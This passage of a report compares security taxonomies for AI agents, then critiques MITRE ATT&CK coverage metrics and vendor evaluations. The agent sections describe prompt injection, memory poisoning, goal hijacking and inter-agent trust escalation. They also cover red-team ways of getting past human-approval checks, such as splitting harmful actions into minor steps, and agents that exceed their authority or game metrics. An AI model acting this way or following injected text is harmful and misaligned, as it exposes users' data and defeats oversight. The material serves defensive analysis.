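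Several organisations have therefore built or revised taxonomies for agents. The best known are Microsoft, Cisco, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Academic researchers have also built taxonomies.

### Why network categories fit agents badly

Security products look for malicious code, but an attack on an agent can consist entirely of ordinary sentences. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* illustrates this with supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a component that the victim later installs. Instead of adding malicious code to the component, as in a traditional attack, the attacker can rewrite a tool's description. This changes the agent's behaviour "without touching any binary", so a scanner that checks only the program files would miss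 the attack.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that SQL injection, which has no entry of its own in MITRE ATT&CK, is a misleading precedent for dismissing prompt injection. SQL injection usually harms only the database it reaches, while prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to use. The same basic trick may leak an email, open an internet-connected window or run a program. It can also arrive in an image or a sound recording, and it doesn't produce the same result every time. A defender learns very little from a single label that covers all of this.

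Agents also trust one another on the basis of messages in ordinary language. An intruder on an ordinary network often moves between machines with stolen credentials, which leaves a record of logins. In what Microsoft calls inter-agent trust escalation, a compromised agent claims a role or permission it doesn't have, and the agent coordinating the work accepts the claim. Misplaced trust can also cause errors without an attacker. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes one agent that takes the wrong customer number from a conversation and passes it to a second agent, which assumes the number is valid and fetches the wrong person's account. An attacker who can influence the first agent could exploit the same trust without breaking into the second.

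Harm can also build up over a session without any single step looking wrong. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agents that answer business questions by querying a company's databases. A user may be entitled to make every query in a session, but the answers together may reveal something confidential. Access controls that check one query at a time can miss this. Wang and colleagues add that security rules may become less prominent as a session fills with results, so the agent may do something late in the session that it would have refused earlier.

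These differences pass the test that MITRE applied to SQL injection, because they call for different defences. Defenders have to check tool descriptions as carefully as code, give agents identities that other agents can verify, and monitor whole sessions. But MITRE can add entries for new kinds of attack, as it did for poisoned tools, so the need for new defences doesn't by itself justify a new taxonomy. The case is strongest for harm that builds up over several actions, because analysts label actions one by one and no single action deserves a label. ATLAS's entry for poisoning a conversation thread covers an attacker who plants text early in a session, but it doesn't fit a user whose questions are each permitted but together cause a leak.

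### What each scheme sorts by

Microsoft organises its taxonomy by failure mode, the way a system goes wrong, because the taxonomy is for people who build and test agents. A builder can ask of each category whether it could happen in their system and which control would stop it, and the attacker's motive hardly matters to either question. Version 1, from April 2025, was based on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling with other companies and Microsoft's early experience. It separated failures that only agents have, such as impersonation of an agent, from older problems that agents make worse, such as memory poisoning.

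Version 2 followed in June 2026 with seven more categories. Three of them cover compromised supply chains, trust escalation between agents, and session context contamination, in which an attacker introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning. The other four are:

- **Goal hijacking**, in which instructions that seem to fit the task quietly redirect the agent to a different end, without fully compromising the agent.
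- **Visual attacks on computer-use agents**, which operate a screen as a person would. The attacker might hide text that is too small for people to read.
- **MCP and plugin abuse**, such as a malicious server that overrides the behaviour of a trusted one.
- **Capability disclosure**, in which an agent reveals its tools, its memory or its rules for asking a person's approval.

The categories overlap. A poisoned tool description on an MCP server fits both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse, so classifying attacks by failure mode still gives this one multiple labels, as ATLAS does.

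OWASP ranks risks, which suits developers deciding what to fix first. It published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 4 August 2026. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that practitioners again put prompt injection first, although it would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clear-cut cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the same argument could defend almost any ranking against the incident data. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third.

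OWASP has a separate top ten for agents, whose sixth entry is Memory and Context Poisoning. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026) explains that an ordinary prompt injection normally ends with the session, whereas a poisoned memory can survive a restart and take effect weeks later in an unrelated conversation, which is very close to what happens to the office worker.

Cisco's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's objective. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that a company can pick the objectives that would hurt it most and test against everything listed under them. The first version had 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, plus 25 categories of harmful content. The structure is essentially ATT&CK's, and the top two levels are likewise described as the "why" and the "how". Unlike ATT&CK, Cisco's taxonomy files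 each technique under only one objective, though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often serves several.

Nine months later, Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* introduced a second version with two large changes. Cisco merged jailbreaking (getting a model past its safety rules) into Goal Hijacking, the objective that already covered prompt injection, because it expected that five researchers would disagree about whether to label the hardest attacks jailbreaking or prompt injection. It also added an objective called Agentic Autonomy Failures, for agents that exceed their authority, drift from their goal or game a metric without any outside instruction. These failures are worth recording, but they fit awkwardly in a list of attackers' objectives because they have no attacker.

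NIST's draft *Adversarial Machine Learning*, released on 9 November 2026 with comments due by 18 December, classifies attacks by type of machine learning, by stage in the system's life cycle, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is meant to give other standards a common terminology. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agentic systems and has a new index of attacks on them, so that people can refer to individual attacks precisely. NIST first added an index in the 2025 edition. Vassilev, one of the taxonomy's authors, said the index would help with products that check compliance, among other things.

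Brodt and colleagues sort attacks by stage, as Lockheed Martin's kill chain does. They divide attacks that use malware-like prompts, which they call "promptware", into seven stages: Initial Access, Privilege Escalation, Reconnaissance, Persistence, Command and Control, Lateral Movement and Actions on Objective. The first six share their names with ATT&CK tactics, and the last comes from Lockheed Martin. They designed this scheme for language models, but its stages are much the same as those in the network schemes.

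The stages cover different activities, though. Privilege Escalation means jailbreaking, because the attacker gains the ability to make the model do things it would otherwise refuse. Reconnaissance happens after the attacker gets in, when the planted text makes the model find out which files and tools it can reach. In ATT&CK, that would be Discovery, and Reconnaissance covers the information attackers gather before they get in.

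Brodt and colleagues coded 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their table shows how many stages each attack went through.

| Period | Attacks | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

That makes 22 attacks with four or more stages. The abstract gives "at least twenty-one", and the introduction gives at least fifteen, which is the number for the last period alone. No attack had six or seven stages.

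The figures suggest that attacks are getting longer, but most of the 36 are researchers' demonstrations, and researchers have good reason to publish something more elaborate than the last paper. The totals also depend heavily on Privilege Escalation, which all 22 longer attacks include. Many of the entries for that stage are "instruction override", which is hard to distinguish from prompt injection itself. Another is a tool that the application called automatically, which is hardly jailbreaking. Without that stage, only nine attacks would still have four stages.

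PIAtlas sorts by something much narrower, the way an attacker constructs the injected text. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, start from the number of texts an attacker could try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^250 possible sequences of 50 tokens, so no tester can search them all. Attackers tend to reuse a few strategies, and Damianakis and Psounis group these into six classes. Each class works on a different part of the text:

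- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how easily an inspector can read it
- the reason it gives for complying
- the situation or role it sets up
- the form of response it asks for

They leave out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording. A poisoned memory is therefore only a new channel for familiar kinds of text.

Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether similarly constructed attacks actually resemble one another. They used a language model to represent each attack as a list of numbers, instructing it to focus on how the prompt was constructed rather than what it requested. They then grouped similar attacks without using the taxonomy's labels. Agreement between these groups and the taxonomy was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. The categories therefore reflect a real pattern in the text but leave much of it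 unexplained.

### The running example in four schemes

The table below labels the whole attack on the office worker's agent. The NIST row uses the 2025 edition's categories, as the OECD summarises them.

| Scheme | Labels | What they help a defender find out | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cross-domain prompt injection; memory poisoning | Which parts of the agent need fixing | Whether the outsider obtained any data |
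| OWASP, both lists | Prompt Injection; Memory and Context Poisoning; Sensitive Information Disclosure | Which weaknesses to deal with first | The order of events |
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection; privacy violation | Which property of the system the outsider attacked | The separate steps, which all come after deployment |
| Promptware kill chain | Initial Access; Persistence; Actions on Objective; perhaps Privilege Escalation | How far the attack got and where someone could have stopped it | Why the agent could send the records out at all |

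The labels involve some judgement. Microsoft's goal hijacking might also apply, depending on whether the planted instructions seemed to fit the worker's task. Privilege Escalation applies only if the outsider had to get the model past a refusal. An agent that routinely emails customer records might not refuse. The attack would then have three stages and fall outside the 22 longer ones.

Cisco would put the attack under Goal Hijacking, because a poisoned document redirected the agent. PIAtlas can't classify it without the outsider's exact words, which the example doesn't include and many incident reports wouldn't either.

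Agent-specific schemes help with the step that ATLAS doesn't handle well, when the agent retrieves the stored instruction in a later session. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. In the first, the instruction stays in an item such as an email or document and has an effect only when the system looks that item up. In the second, it is stored in the assistant's long-term memory and enters every later conversation. A defender can use this distinction to tell whether the worker's next session is certain to be affected or only likely to be. But saving and retrieving the instruction share one label, so an analyst still can't mark the moment in the later session when a check might have stopped the theft.

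### What a year of red teaming confirmed

Microsoft's red team has seen much of this chain in practice. Microsoft reports that over twelve months of tests on deployed agents, injection through outside content was the most reliable way in, and the testers often combined it with memory poisoning. They needed only one successful injection, because the agent then carried the instruction into later sessions by itself.

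Testers exploited weaknesses in human approval most consistently. Many agents are supposed to ask a person before doing something risky. Testers got around this by wearing people down with requests, exploiting systems that asked only some of the time, and splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. In several tests, an outside input led to data theft or movement into other systems, and nobody had to do anything after starting the agent. The office worker might therefore get no warning even if the firm requires approval for sending records.

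The findings also support the argument about harm that builds up gradually. Contaminated sessions and gradual escalation were "highly effective and difficult to detect". Detecting them requires analysing the whole session, which most of the systems couldn't do. In many of the most damaging attacks, the testers first had to learn how the system worked, and often they could do this just by asking it.

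This is useful evidence from people who tested real systems, but Microsoft describes frequencies as "high" or "very high" and gives no counts. It also reports that the year's work showed some of the first version's predictions to be wrong, but doesn't say which ones. Readers would learn a lot from that list, since a category that testers looked for and never found might not belong in the taxonomy. Because the team that wrote the taxonomy also ran the tests, its members may have been more likely to notice failures they had already named.

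### How much of the multi-agent problem existing frameworks cover

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published what they call the first empirical comparison of security frameworks for multi-agent systems. They were responding to NIST's January request for information on agent security (Federal Register, 2026).

Nguyen and colleagues began by writing an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems. They then had a generative AI model go through it, propose threats, and explain why each one differed from those already known for single AI models. This produced about 1,700 candidates. An expert certified by the chip company Nvidia reviewed the list, and the final taxonomy has 193 threats in nine categories. The team scored 16 frameworks against every threat on a three-point scale, with an average of 2 as the minimum they expected.

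The frameworks scored poorly, with the lowest averages for non-determinism (1.231), meaning that the same input can lead an agent to act differently each time, and data leakage (1.340). Five threats got no coverage from any framework. OWASP's agentic work came first overall with 65.3% and led on system design, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office led on development and operation. Both are among the newer, agent-oriented frameworks, so the ranking supports the case for frameworks that focus on agents.

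OWASP's overall score of 65.3% is most likely its average rating on a scale from 1 to 3, divided by 3. It can't be a simple measure of coverage, because Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category. On that scale, OWASP would have averaged about 1.96, just under the expected minimum, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%.

The method also biases scores downward. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to propose threats that differ from the documented ones, so the frameworks were unlikely to cover them well. Some threats also overlap. One entry covers both tools that run invisibly behind inline suggestions and chat interfaces that don't show which tools ran. Two later entries cover these problems separately, so a framework that neglects them loses points repeatedly. The comparison does show that older frameworks contain little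 about agents working together, but a buyer can't use it to judge how much protection any framework provides.

Chang and colleagues had made a simpler comparison in December 2025, in which Cisco's framework got a "Yes" in all seven rows. ATLAS got a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, although MITRE had added a batch of agent techniques to it that autumn.

### The cost of many schemes, and whether crosswalks solve it

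Each new scheme makes it harder to compare results. Damianakis and Psounis found more than a dozen taxonomies of prompt injection and jailbreaking, organised on incompatible principles. In their view, the lists from NIST, MITRE and OWASP have little in common beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. They also surveyed more than twenty public datasets of attacks and found no standard set of categories in any of them. Narrower schemes also keep appearing. For example, Wang and colleagues built one just for agents that work with databases, with three goals, seven tactics and fourteen techniques.

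Schemes also use the same words for different things. Cisco's second version classifies every jailbreak as goal hijacking, while Microsoft reserves the term for quiet redirection that stops short of a full compromise. Brodt and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a separate stage, but Cisco stopped separating it from injection because people could not apply the distinction reliably. A company that received incident reports based on these different schemes could not simply add up the jailbreaks they listed.

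The usual answer is a crosswalk, a table that links the entries of one taxonomy to those of another. This works well when the entries mean nearly the same thing. ATLAS's entry for poisoned memory, Microsoft's memory poisoning and OWASP's Memory and Context Poisoning are close enough to share one row, and most people who use one list could then follow a report based on another.

Crosswalks work much less well between schemes that classify attacks by different properties. In the most ambitious attempt so far, Damianakis and Psounis placed the categories of 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes on PIAtlas's single axis. They found that the earlier schemes spread information about how attacks are constructed across categories meant for other purposes. For instance, knowing that an attack is memory poisoning doesn't reveal its PIAtlas class, because the attacker could have constructed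 the planted text in any of six ways. Someone would have to examine the text to classify it.

Someone also has to keep the crosswalks up to date. In Cisco's first version the identifier OB-002 meant Jailbreak, but in the second it means Agentic Autonomy Failures. If a company uses an old crosswalk to translate a new report about an agent that exceeded its authority, it will mislabel the report as a jailbreak, and the software won't raise an error because the identifier is still valid. The work also multiplies with the number of schemes. Linking ATT&CK, ATLAS and the six schemes from Microsoft, OWASP, Cisco, NIST, Brodt and colleagues, and Damianakis and Psounis directly to one another would take 28 crosswalks. Linking the other seven to a common list would take only seven, but everyone would have to agree on that list, which is much of what MITRE's supporters wanted.

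Whether a separate scheme is worth this trouble depends largely on what it sorts by. Microsoft's failure modes and PIAtlas's classes give builders and testers information they can't easily get from a list of attackers' goals. Cisco's objectives and the promptware stages are much closer to ATLAS's tactics, so they could probably be proposals to MITRE instead. Either way, a firm that investigates an attack should keep the planted text and the agent's logs along with the labels, so that it can reclassify the attack under any scheme it later needs.

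## The case that shared matrices reward counting over security

Sceptics expect people to misuse any popular matrix in the same way, whether or not MITRE publishes it. Once most buyers know the matrix, they ask how much of it a product covers, and vendors compete to report a high number. Coverage is the share of a taxonomy's entries for which a defender has a detection. The easiest way to raise it is to write one rule for each empty cell, even if the rule would catch few real attacks. The result is coverage theatre, a high figure from which a buyer can learn little about whether the product would stop an attack.

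ATT&CK has been popular for long enough to test this. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge products they had already deployed. Consultants audit their clients' ATT&CK coverage, and insurers may start to consider it when they set premiums. Virkud and colleagues also found at least 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising, including Vectra AI, which advertised coverage of over 90%. Staff at a cyber-risk assessment company said their customers often chose products because of such advertisements and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

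### What a green cell stands for

Most teams present coverage as a heat map, a copy of the matrix with coloured cells. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes the usual colours as green for covered and red for not covered. Feffer criticises this practice from inside MITRE, which publishes the matrix, as the lead for detection engineering at its Center for Threat-Informed Defense.

Teams colour cells green for very different reasons. Black Lantern Security's *Mapping Windows Audit Log Settings to MITRE Data Sources for Rabobank-CDC DeTT&CT* explains how to colour a map by the types of log a company collects, without considering the quality of the data or whether anyone has written a detection. That is a reasonable first step, and the guide is open about what it leaves out, but a manager who sees only the finished map can't tell it from a map of tested detections. A collected log may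 also contain nothing useful. A practitioner with almost 20 years' experience, writing for the training organisation SANS, describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes, which those logs never contain.

More often, a cell turns green because someone has written a rule, which may be very narrow, and tagged it with the technique. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024), from a security company's series on detection, offers a good way to check. If two tools do the same thing at the functional level and a rule catches only one of them, the rule detects the tool rather than the behaviour. A team that gets an alert when it tries its rule against a single tool hasn't learned which of the two the rule detects. Its green cell may place the detection at the top of Bianco's pyramid when it belongs near the bottom.

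Suppose a matrix has ten techniques, and attackers know ten procedures (specific ways of carrying out a technique) for each. Product A catches one procedure in each of eight techniques. Its vendor can truthfully report 80% coverage, but the product catches only 8 of the 100 procedures. Product B catches every procedure for two techniques and nothing else, so its vendor can report only 20% coverage even though it catches 20 procedures.

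| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported technique coverage | 80% | 20% |
| Procedures caught | 8% | 20% |
| Chance of at least one alert during an attack that uses five techniques | 34% | 78% |

The last row assumes that the attacker picks five of the ten techniques at random and then one procedure at random for each. Product A scores above 8% there because the attacker has to get past it several times, which is the old kill chain argument. Its score is still less than half that of the product with a quarter of its coverage. Real attackers don't choose at random, and one who can buy Product A and test against it will use the 92 procedures it misses.

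### What three commercial products covered

Virkud and colleagues at the University of Illinois looked for this problem in real products. They examined the detection rules of Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, which can all detect attacks on endpoints (individual computers such as laptops and servers), as they stood in October 2022. Each rule searches for a known kind of suspicious activity, and its developers tag it with one or more ATT&CK techniques. The researchers also examined Sigma, a public collection of rules that volunteers write, and compared all four rule sets with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK.

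| Rule set | Tagged rules | Techniques covered |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 79% |

Many of the covered techniques depended on rules that the developers rated as low priority. When the researchers kept only rules with a high risk score, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black rates severity instead of risk, and its coverage fell much less, from 55% to 46%, when they kept only high-severity rules. The number of rules per technique also varied widely. In each product, between 10% and 13% of techniques had a single rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers run malicious code through a trusted system program. A simple heat map shows a technique in the same green whether it has one rule or 142.

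None of the three commercial products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these and agreed on likely reasons, often more than one per technique. These were the most common:

| Likely reason for having no rule | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known ways of detecting it are ineffective | 21 | Malware that runs only if it recognises the intended victim's system |
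| It targets systems other than endpoints | 13 | Compromised cloud servers |
| Detection depends on the customer's own applications | 9 | Stealing an application's access token |
| MITRE's detection advice was too vague | 9 | Taking data from a store of configuration settings |
| It happens on someone else's systems | 8 | Studying a company through its social media |

MITRE itself warned on its page that detection would work poorly for 14 of the 21 techniques in the first row. An endpoint product therefore can't honestly reach 100% coverage. A vendor could fill the cells for those 14 techniques only with rules that rarely fire or that fire constantly on ordinary activity.

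This finding also counts against the simplest version of the sceptics' argument, that buyers reward only filled cells. If that were true, vendors would have filled the matrix, since a bad rule takes little effort to write, but in 2022 the three vendors had left roughly half of it empty. The people who write the rules apparently have standards that the vendors don't advertise. Virkud and colleagues point out this contradiction, and say they are criticising the metric, not the products.

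### The same threat under different labels

Counting cells also assumes that two vendors who detect the same thing will colour the same cell. To check this, the researchers searched the rules for named threats, such as a piece of malware, a software flaw or a hacking group. They found 37 threats that at least two of the products mentioned. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique label. The labels matched completely for only one threat. Across all 37, the products agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%. For the nine threats that all three products mentioned, they agreed on 4 of 141 labels.

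Those figures overstate the disagreement. A hacking group does many things, and one vendor may have written a rule about its emails while another wrote one about its malware. For FIN7, a criminal group, the products used 14 techniques between them with no overlap, but their rules may have covered different parts of FIN7's work. The case studies are better evidence because the rules in them look for the same activity.

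In one case, a single logged event would have set off a rule in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic labelled their rules Access Token Manipulation, while Splunk labelled its rule with two other techniques, Command and Scripting Interpreter and Create or Modify System Process. In another case, Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of a program that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic filed its rule under Command and Control and Splunk under Exfiltration. An analyst using Elastic would think an intruder was trying to control the machine, while one using Splunk would suspect data theft. Virkud and colleagues consider both labels reasonable. They also found similar rules with different labels inside one product.

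MITRE staff who saw the results weren't very worried. One argued that varied labels could even be good, because buyers ought to look at the details of what a product detects. That's fair for an experienced analyst reading one alert, but it doesn't help someone comparing two coverage figures, because the same detection can count toward different techniques depending on who tagged it. The same problem affects anyone using the figures to decide on a second product. The three products together covered 138 of the 191 techniques, far more than any one of them, but some of that gain may come from different labels for the same detections.

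The percentages are four years old and don't describe what these products cover today. The researchers ignored sub-techniques because vendors rarely used them in tags, and chose the products partly because their rules were available, unlike most vendors' rules. They also didn't run any attacks, so neither 25% nor 52% is a detection rate. Their conclusion that technique coverage is "a poor measure" of detection capability rests on problems with the labels and the empty cells, which don't depend on the exact percentages.

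Three members of the group have since studied how contributors to Sigma write and review such rules (Virkud, Wang and Bates, *Credible Threat Detection?*, presented in August 2026). Contributors keep revising the rules, especially to reduce false alarms, and an active community of users reports problems. But quality control is informal, and some contributors are inexperienced. When rules move between Sigma and commercial products, the versions diverge, and in some cases the community's edits seem to have made a rule easier to evade. A rule keeps its tag when it is edited, so an edit can weaken detection without changing the colour of the cell in the matrix.

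### How MITRE tests products

MITRE also tests products against live attacks in a programme called ATT&CK Evaluations. In each round, it recreates the methods of one or two real attack groups on a test network where vendors have installed their products. In the detection test, the attack runs to the end while the products report what they detect. In the protection test, the products can block the attack.

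MITRE divides the attack into steps and sub-steps and records how each product responded to each sub-step. In the 2022 round the possible results were:

- **None:** the product has no data showing that the event happened.
- **Telemetry:** it recorded the event but did not judge it malicious.
- **General:** it raised an alarm without explaining the action.
- **Tactic:** it also identified why the attacker did it.
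- **Technique:** it identified both why and how.

The last three count as analytic coverage. MITRE publishes all the results and refuses to rank the vendors.

MITRE names no winner, so many vendors declare themselves the winner. In *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) reanalysed about 16,400 detection results from four rounds between 2018 and 2022. In the round that imitated the groups Carbanak and FIN7, for example, CrowdStrike reported 100% detection across all 20 steps. Of the 174 sub-steps in those steps, its product missed 22, detected 88 without raising an alarm, and raised an alarm for 64, or 37%. Presumably the company counted a whole step as detected if the product detected any one of its sub-steps, just as Product A's techniques were counted.

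The reanalysis also has the best evidence that a technique is too broad a unit to count. In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, every product recorded the sub-steps labelled Archive Collected Data, in which an attacker bundles up stolen files. In the next round, only one product out of 30 did. The attackers in the second round bundled their files differently, which probably explains the drop better than a decline in the products, but ATT&CK has the same label for both methods. If a vendor had coloured the technique's cell green after the first round, that cell would have been nearly worthless as a guide to the second. Shen and colleagues suggest counting smaller units, such as the different ways of implementing a technique.

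They also found that products recognize attacks better from sequences of actions than from single actions. In the 2022 protection tests, 21 of 22 products blocked each of two long attacks. MITRE cut a later part of the intrusion into short separate tests, and 12 of 22 products blocked the hardest one, which had only two steps. Copying a disk may be an administrator making a backup, and a product needs the earlier steps to identify it as part of an attack. Coverage figures don't measure this ability because they treat each technique separately.

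In MITRE's favor, Shen and colleagues also found that the average share of recorded actions that set off an alarm rose from about 70% to about 86% between the last two rounds they studied. Part of the rise may come from easier attacks, since the attacks differed from round to round, or from vendors learning to do well in the test. But vendors do improve their products to prepare for it, and some of that work probably helps customers.

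### Perfect scores and false alarms

A product that raises an alarm for everything would get a perfect detection score. The data that Shen and colleagues had from MITRE didn't include the number of false alarms, so they couldn't distinguish accurate products from ones that raise many false alarms. *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, gives the example of File and Directory Discovery, a technique in the test that means looking through folders. Because employees do that all day, a sensible security team might want a record of it but no alarm. A product set up that way looks worse in the results than one that raises an alarm every time.

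MITRE has since added tests with harmless activity. William Booth, who ran the evaluations, told CyberScoop after the 2024 round that "some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates". In the 2025 round, three vendors (Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos) blocked harmless activity, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. Sophos and Trend Micro also produced hundreds of alerts in the detection tests, though customers might not see all of them, while CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful per scenario. Sophos summarized its detection results as "Zero misses", which was accurate for the sub-steps it covered, but a customer who read only that phrase would not learn that Sophos had also blocked harmless activity.

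Other vendors advertise the same way. Palo Alto Networks reported "100% technique-level detections" in the last two rounds it entered. Field Effect (2026), a managed security company, says it delivered useful detections for 100% of attack steps in 2024. The company is not listed among the participants in that year's main round, so the figure probably comes from MITRE's separate test of managed services.

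### Which vendors still take part

The main round, called Enterprise, had 12 participants in 2018 and 30 in 2022. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports 30 again in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. MITRE (2025) lists the eleven as Acronis, AhnLab, CrowdStrike, Cyberani, Cybereason, Cynet, ESET, Sophos, Trend Micro, WatchGuard and WithSecure. Eight of them were also on MITRE's 2024 list. The other eleven companies on that list did not return in 2025, including Bitdefender, Check Point, Cisco, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and Trellix.

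Microsoft announced its withdrawal from MITRE's evaluations in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed theirs on 12 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). Palo Alto Networks said it was adjusting the focus of its engineering and testing staff, and SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to prioritise its product. A sceptic would add that a company with two perfect scores has nothing to gain from a harder test. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, gave this some support when he told Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE makes the test harder every year and "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". But nobody outside these companies knows how they decided, and preparing for the test does take engineers away from other work.

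Some vendors still support independent testing. In September 2026 the British testing company SE Labs announced a programme called PIVOT, whose participants include CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Broadcom. Its testers imitate known groups, follow each attack to the end and record how far it got. The results, which SE Labs expects to publish in January 2027, should show buyers which products interrupted an attack early and which noticed it but let the attacker continue. MITRE's 2025 round moved in the same direction, giving more weight to blocking attacks and to producing fewer, more useful alerts. Both designs come closer to measuring what customers want than a count of techniques does.

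### MITRE's proposed measures

MITRE warns users in its guidance not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique, but such advice evidently didn't stop the advertisements. In September 2026, MITRE offered a replacement for the figure as part of its Summiting the Pyramid research.

Feffer's proposal starts with the implementation, her term for a behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique. It is broader than a procedure because it ignores details such as the group responsible or the file name. For example, an attacker who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can create the scheduled task through PowerShell, through a command-line program or by editing the Registry, where Windows stores its settings. These methods leave different traces, so they need different detections. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules can detect two, the team reports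 2/8. The implementation is very nearly the finer unit that Shen and colleagues had asked for two years earlier.

The second measure, detection quality, has two parts. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal a rule detects. Precision is how well that signal separates malicious from normal activity. More robust signals are often less precise, as at the higher levels of Bianco's pyramid.

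A free tool, the Detection Coverage Calculator, works out both measures automatically. It reads rules in Sigma's format, compares them with a catalogue of implementations and looks up scores for the data each rule uses. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has tried the approach in two case studies. One used 144 Sigma rules for Windows security logs and found that ATT&CK tags alone don't show how deep or good the coverage is. The other looked at the attack group Volt Typhoon's behaviour and found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in which implementations are covered.

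The new measure gives the invented Product A 1/10 for eight techniques and 0/10 for the other two, so the trick no longer works. The measure still has limits. MITRE built the catalogue from ATT&CK's own examples and a public set of attack tests, using a language model to sort them, so the denominator contains only published methods, and a team that scores 8/8 may still miss an unpublished one. The fraction also gives rare and common methods the same weight. The calculator scores a rule's text without running an attack, so it can't detect that a company has switched off the log the rule depends on.

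Buyers often can't use the calculator, because it needs access to the rules and most leading vendors keep theirs secret. A company can measure the rules it writes itself, and Splunk and Elastic publish theirs, though someone may have to convert them to Sigma's format first. For many other products, a buyer would have to trust a fraction calculated by the vendor, much as buyers now trust the vendor's percentage.

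### Techniques that look like normal work

In its second reply, which deals with false alarms, MITRE calls a technique ambiguous if the data defenders usually collect can't show whether the intent was malicious. For example, MITRE dropped one protection test from the 2025 evaluation because the attack, which changes which login services a company trusts, was too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. If the people who staged the attack had that difficulty, a green cell for such a technique deserves some suspicion.

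The remedy is to use context to infer intent, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* describes how to do this partly from other techniques that occur alongside the ambiguous one. In *Context to Confidence*, Cunningham and Feffer (2026) then worked out the minimum set of logs a team needs. They score each log source on six criteria. Three concern the source itself: how detailed it is, how much data it produces and how quickly it reports. The other three depend on the technique: how hard the source is to evade, how many implementations it can reveal and how much it helps establish intent. Cost is a separate, optional score because it varies so much between companies.

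This is sound advice for a team choosing what to collect, and it takes account of the problem that Virkud and colleagues found behind many empty cells, but it hasn't yet been shown to improve detection. Seven companies, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, helped to validate the scoring. Cunningham and Feffer report no figures on how it changes false alarms and missed detections, and instead ask readers to try it and observe the changes themselves.

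### Detection strategies in place of short notes

The third reply is that MITRE changed ATT&CK's detection notes in version 18. *From Text to Telemetry*, an article on Google Cloud's security community site, uses the example of SMB/Windows Admin Shares, a technique in which an intruder reaches other machines through shared folders. The old advice might have been one sentence about watching for access by unauthorised accounts or programs, so a team could write almost any rule and claim to have followed it.

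Kovacs (2025), in *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*, explains that each new detection strategy sets out a general approach to detecting a technique, and the analytics under it give the logic for each platform, such as Windows or Linux. For the shared-folder technique, the analytics name behaviours to look for, such as the creation of a new service on the other machine. Each analytic has its own identifier, so a team can report which ones it has implemented.

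That should help with the nine techniques whose advice was too vague to turn into a rule, but not much with techniques that leave no trace on the customer's machines. It also doesn't make counting harder. Version 20 has 703 detection strategies for 706 techniques and sub-techniques, so a vendor who reported the share of strategies it had implemented would be counting almost the same cells under a new name. Readers would have to look at the analytics under each strategy to see the difference.

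### Measurement and incentives

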